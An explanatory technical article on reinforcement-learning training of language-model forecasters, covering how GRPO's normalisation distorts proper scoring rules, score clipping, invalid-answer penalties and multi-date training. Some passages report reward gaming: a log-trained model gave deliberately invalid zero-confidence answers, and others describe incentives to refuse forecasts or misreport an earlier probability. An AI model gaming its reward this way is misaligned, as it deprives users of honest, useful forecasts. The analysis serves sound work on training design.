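Suppose many questions look alike to a model, and 80% of the events they ask about happen. On one of these questions, the model samples two forecasts, 0.78 and 0.82. They are equally far from 0.8, so training should favor neither. The table shows the adjusted Brier score of the higher forecast.

| Adjustment | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
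|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's average | +0.008 | −0.032 | 0 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The higher forecast, 0.82, usually scores slightly better than the lower one but occasionally scores much worse. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these gains and losses the same size, so training favors the forecast that scores better more often. With two answers, this is the same as the earlier contest for a single prize, in which the winner's margin does not matter.

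The same distortion occurs in larger groups. Let G be the convex function behind the scoring rule. A small increase in the report p changes the score at the rate (1 − p)G″(p) if the event happens and −pG″(p) if it does not. If the sampled reports cluster around p, the standard deviation of their scores is therefore proportional to 1 − p in the first case and to p in the second. For a correct belief of q, dividing by it trains the model toward the odds

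q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p).

When the reports cluster around the correct belief of 0.8, these odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94, instead of 4 to 1. The factor G″(p) cancels, so the result is the same for the Brier score, the log score and any other smooth, strictly proper rule for yes/no events.

The target also moves as the model approaches it. Once the reports cluster around 0.94, the target rises to 0.985, or odds of 64 to 1. Whenever q is above 0.5, the target is higher than the current reports, so the forecasts keep rising toward 1, and when q is below 0.5, they fall toward 0. If q is 0.5, the target equals the current reports, so training does not correct a model that reports 0.7 for a fair coin toss.

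### Experiments with yes/no outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this drift in experiments. They first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly chosen probability of "yes". A minimal model chose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category and received the log score as its reward. Under standard GRPO, it learned to report 0.99 for every category with a probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with a probability below 0.5.

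They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on data from laboratory experiments to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The table compares standard GRPO with three methods that do not divide by the standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other answers, and PPO subtracts a score predicted by a second model.

| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data |
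|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

The result on the artificial data is about what the drift would produce. Probabilities drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so reporting 0.99 for all of them gives an error of 0.24. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because all four methods did about equally well when Bereket and Leskovec counted only whether each forecast was on the right side of 0.5.

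They also found that the distortion is almost absent at first, when the model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It appears as the forecasts begin to cluster, so a short test run could miss it. Policy clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far each update can change the model, had no noticeable effect on calibration.

### Questions with several outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. For a given set of evidence and a large group of answers, they prove that dividing by the standard deviation trains the model toward probabilities proportional to

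q(k)/(σ(k) + ε).

Here q(k) is the correct probability of outcome k, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the answers' scores if k occurs. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The correct probabilities remain the target only if σ(k) is the same for every outcome.

With three or more outcomes, the distortion does not always produce overconfidence. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the sampled forecasts cluster around them, differing only in the probability they give the favorite. Under the Brier score, σ is 1.5 times as large for the favorite as for the other outcomes. The favorite's target falls to 0.31 because its probability is below one half, and the others' targets rise to 0.35. The theorem guarantees sharper forecasts when the more probable outcomes have less variable scores.

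Ye and colleagues tested the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, with and without the division. They used 797 test questions, counting each forecast date separately, and sampled four forecasts for each. The Brier penalties in the table sum the squared gaps over all outcomes, so the worst possible value is 2. The untrained model scored 0.731.

| Reward | Brier penalty with the division | Brier penalty without it | Unusable forecasts with the division | Unusable forecasts without it |
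|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

Training with the division left the model worse than it was before training. About half of the gap between the two Brier-trained models comes from unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score. Unusable forecasts cannot explain the gap between the log-trained models, which produced few of them. Among forecasts that were usable in both versions, the share of correct top choices did not differ significantly. The division mainly damaged calibration, and in these runs it made the models overconfident.

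### Subtracting only the mean

The simplest solution is to leave out the division, and several forecasting projects have done so. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) removed it before Bereket and Leskovec published their explanation. Scoring forecasts against a probability instead of an outcome also avoids the distortion. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used the current market price as the correct answer for 512 Polymarket questions. Each question then has only one possible standard deviation, so the division cannot give its outcomes unequal weights. But the model learns to reproduce the market's mistakes.

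Subtracting the mean is safe only if each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes rewards that depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for giving different answers. It proves that GRPO then rewards each answer for lowering the others' rewards. When the researchers trained a model to match the distribution of human answers to opinion questions, using two samples per question, GRPO pushed the model toward the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A version that credited each answer with its contribution to the group's reward lowered the error to 0.08.

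A developer might train a model to give several forecasts whose average is accurate. If every forecast receives the score of the group's average, all the rewards are equal. Subtracting their mean leaves zero, so the model learns nothing.

### Probability limits, invalid answers and reference models

Developers often limit the log score because a forecast of zero could otherwise earn a reward of minus infinity. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, and they point out that the resulting score is not proper. A forecaster who gives an event one chance in 2,000 can raise their expected score by about 0.0005 by reporting zero, because they get the same score if the event happens and a higher score if it doesn't. Turtel and colleagues instead limit the forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999. No other report then has a higher expected score than the honest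 one, but reports beyond a limit earn the same score as the limit.

An invalid answer also needs a score, and a mild penalty would reward refusing to forecast. If an invalid answer received a Brier penalty of 0.2, a model would score better on average by giving one whenever its belief was between about 0.28 and 0.72. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by scoring invalid answers at least as low as the worst valid forecast. Ye and colleagues add penalties for badly formatted answers and calls to nonexistent tools. They prove that these penalties leave the best forecasts unchanged, provided the model can give those forecasts in the required format.

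A penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before training, changes the best forecast. Suppose the reference model's forecasts for a question follow a bell curve around 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the evidence supports 0.8. Under the Brier score, a penalty weight of 0.001, which Bereket and Leskovec used in the gene experiment, lowers the average forecast that training favors from 0.8 to 0.79, and a weight of 0.05 lowers it to 0.66. Turtel and colleagues left out this penalty so that only the scoring rule would determine the target.

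### Rewarding correct answers as well as honest confidence

For some questions, a model gives an answer and a confidence level instead of a probability for every outcome. If the reward were only the Brier score of the stated confidence, the model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds one point for a correct answer. Shi and colleagues' method gives a forecaster the same bonus when a project succeeds.

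With the bonus, honesty is again the best strategy for any given answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for any bounded proper score if the bonus is large enough. As with the bonus for a successful project, no finite bonus is large enough under the log score. The table shows the expected reward for an honest confidence report with a one-point bonus.

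| Chance that the answer is right | Bonus plus Brier score | Bonus plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Under the log score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt unless the attempt has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, an honest attempt always earns more, but only slightly when the question is hard. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward.

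Damani and colleagues tested both rewards on a simple task in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next one. The model trained with the log score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. However, the instructions for both models explicitly allowed the invalid answer.

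The log-trained model did not collapse in this way on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages. It answered 59.5% of them correctly, compared with 62.1% for the Brier-trained model and 63.0% for a model trained only to be correct. Adding the Brier score to training for correctness therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points and cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03.

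### Five scoring rules, one model

Even when the training algorithm still rewards honest forecasts most, the choice of scoring rule can affect what a model learns. In the comparison described earlier, Turtel and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the results for all five rules. The last column shows discrimination, the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not.

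| Training reward | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The same report is best under all five rules, but the rules differ in how strongly they correct errors. When a model's reports cluster around p and the correct probability is q, the expected push toward q is proportional to G″(p)(q − p). The push on an error near 0.15 is the same as on an equal error near 0.5 under the Brier score, about twice as large under the log score, about 12 times as large under Beta(2,8), and less than 1% as large under Beta(8,8).

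The factor G″(p) also multiplies the random variation in the update, so no rule gives a clearer signal than another about a single question. The rules differ in how they divide limited training among questions. Beta(8,8) concentrates it on questions with forecasts near 0.5, which leaves little for the many low probabilities in this data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the rules should lead to the same forecasts, but these models trained for only 200 steps.

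The main comparison used only one run per rule, so it cannot establish which rule is best. Turtel and colleagues also trained three models with the log score and three with the Brier score. The average Brier penalty was 0.1651 for the log-trained models and 0.1662 for the Brier-trained ones, a smaller difference than the variation between runs with the same rule. Average calibration error was 0.043 for the log-trained models and 0.066 for the Brier-trained ones, which suggests that the log score's advantage in calibration was not just luck.

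The log-trained and Brier-trained models also seem to have improved in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to separate systematic bias, random variation and useful information about the outcomes. They estimated that the Brier-trained models used more information, while the log-trained ones had less bias and less random variation. This difference was consistent across the three runs. Averaging many forecasts reduces random variation, so a user who can do that might prefer the Brier-trained model, while someone who relies on a single forecast might prefer the log-trained one.

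### Training on several dates

A resolved question can provide more than one training example, because a model can forecast the same event on several dates. Ye and colleagues trained the AlphaBet agent on 1,028 events, averaging almost four forecast dates each. On each date, the agent could search only articles published by then. The researchers scored each forecast separately against the eventual outcome and compared it only with other forecasts made for the same question and date.

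Each forecast therefore has the same incentive as a single report. The outcome is the same for every date, but the correct probability depends on the evidence available at the time, so an honest forecast can be 0.3 in January and 0.9 in March. The training objective adds up the scores instead of averaging them over a question's life, so it avoids the flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found on forecasting platforms.

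Training on several dates lowered the Brier penalty to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event. The benefit was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, and fell to 0.017 for those made in the last three days. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower. Giving the same model articles found by the trained agent instead of the untrained one lowered the penalty by only 0.011–0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

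In another version, the agent kept a notebook that it could read on later dates. The notebook did not help, and the Brier penalty was 0.630. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agent had little reason to write useful notes because training did not reward notes for improving later forecasts. Crediting the notes with some of the later rewards could fix this, but it could also give the agent a reason to misreport.

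The notebook causes a problem because it includes the agent's current probability, which has to match its forecast. Suppose the evidence supports 0.8 on two dates, but on the second date the agent always moves the probability in its notebook a fifth of the way toward 0.5. An honest first forecast of 0.8 then leads to a second forecast of 0.74. If training also rewards the first forecast for the second one's Brier score, the best first forecast is about 0.83, because exaggerating it raises the second forecast to 0.76 and partly corrects the agent's later mistake.

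An agent that was honest on both dates would still earn the highest total, so further training might correct the habit. But the proof that subtracting the mean preserves honesty doesn't cover a forecast that earns later rewards as well as its own score. A developer could reduce the risk by passing later rewards only to the written evidence in the notebook and leaving the probability out of the notebook.
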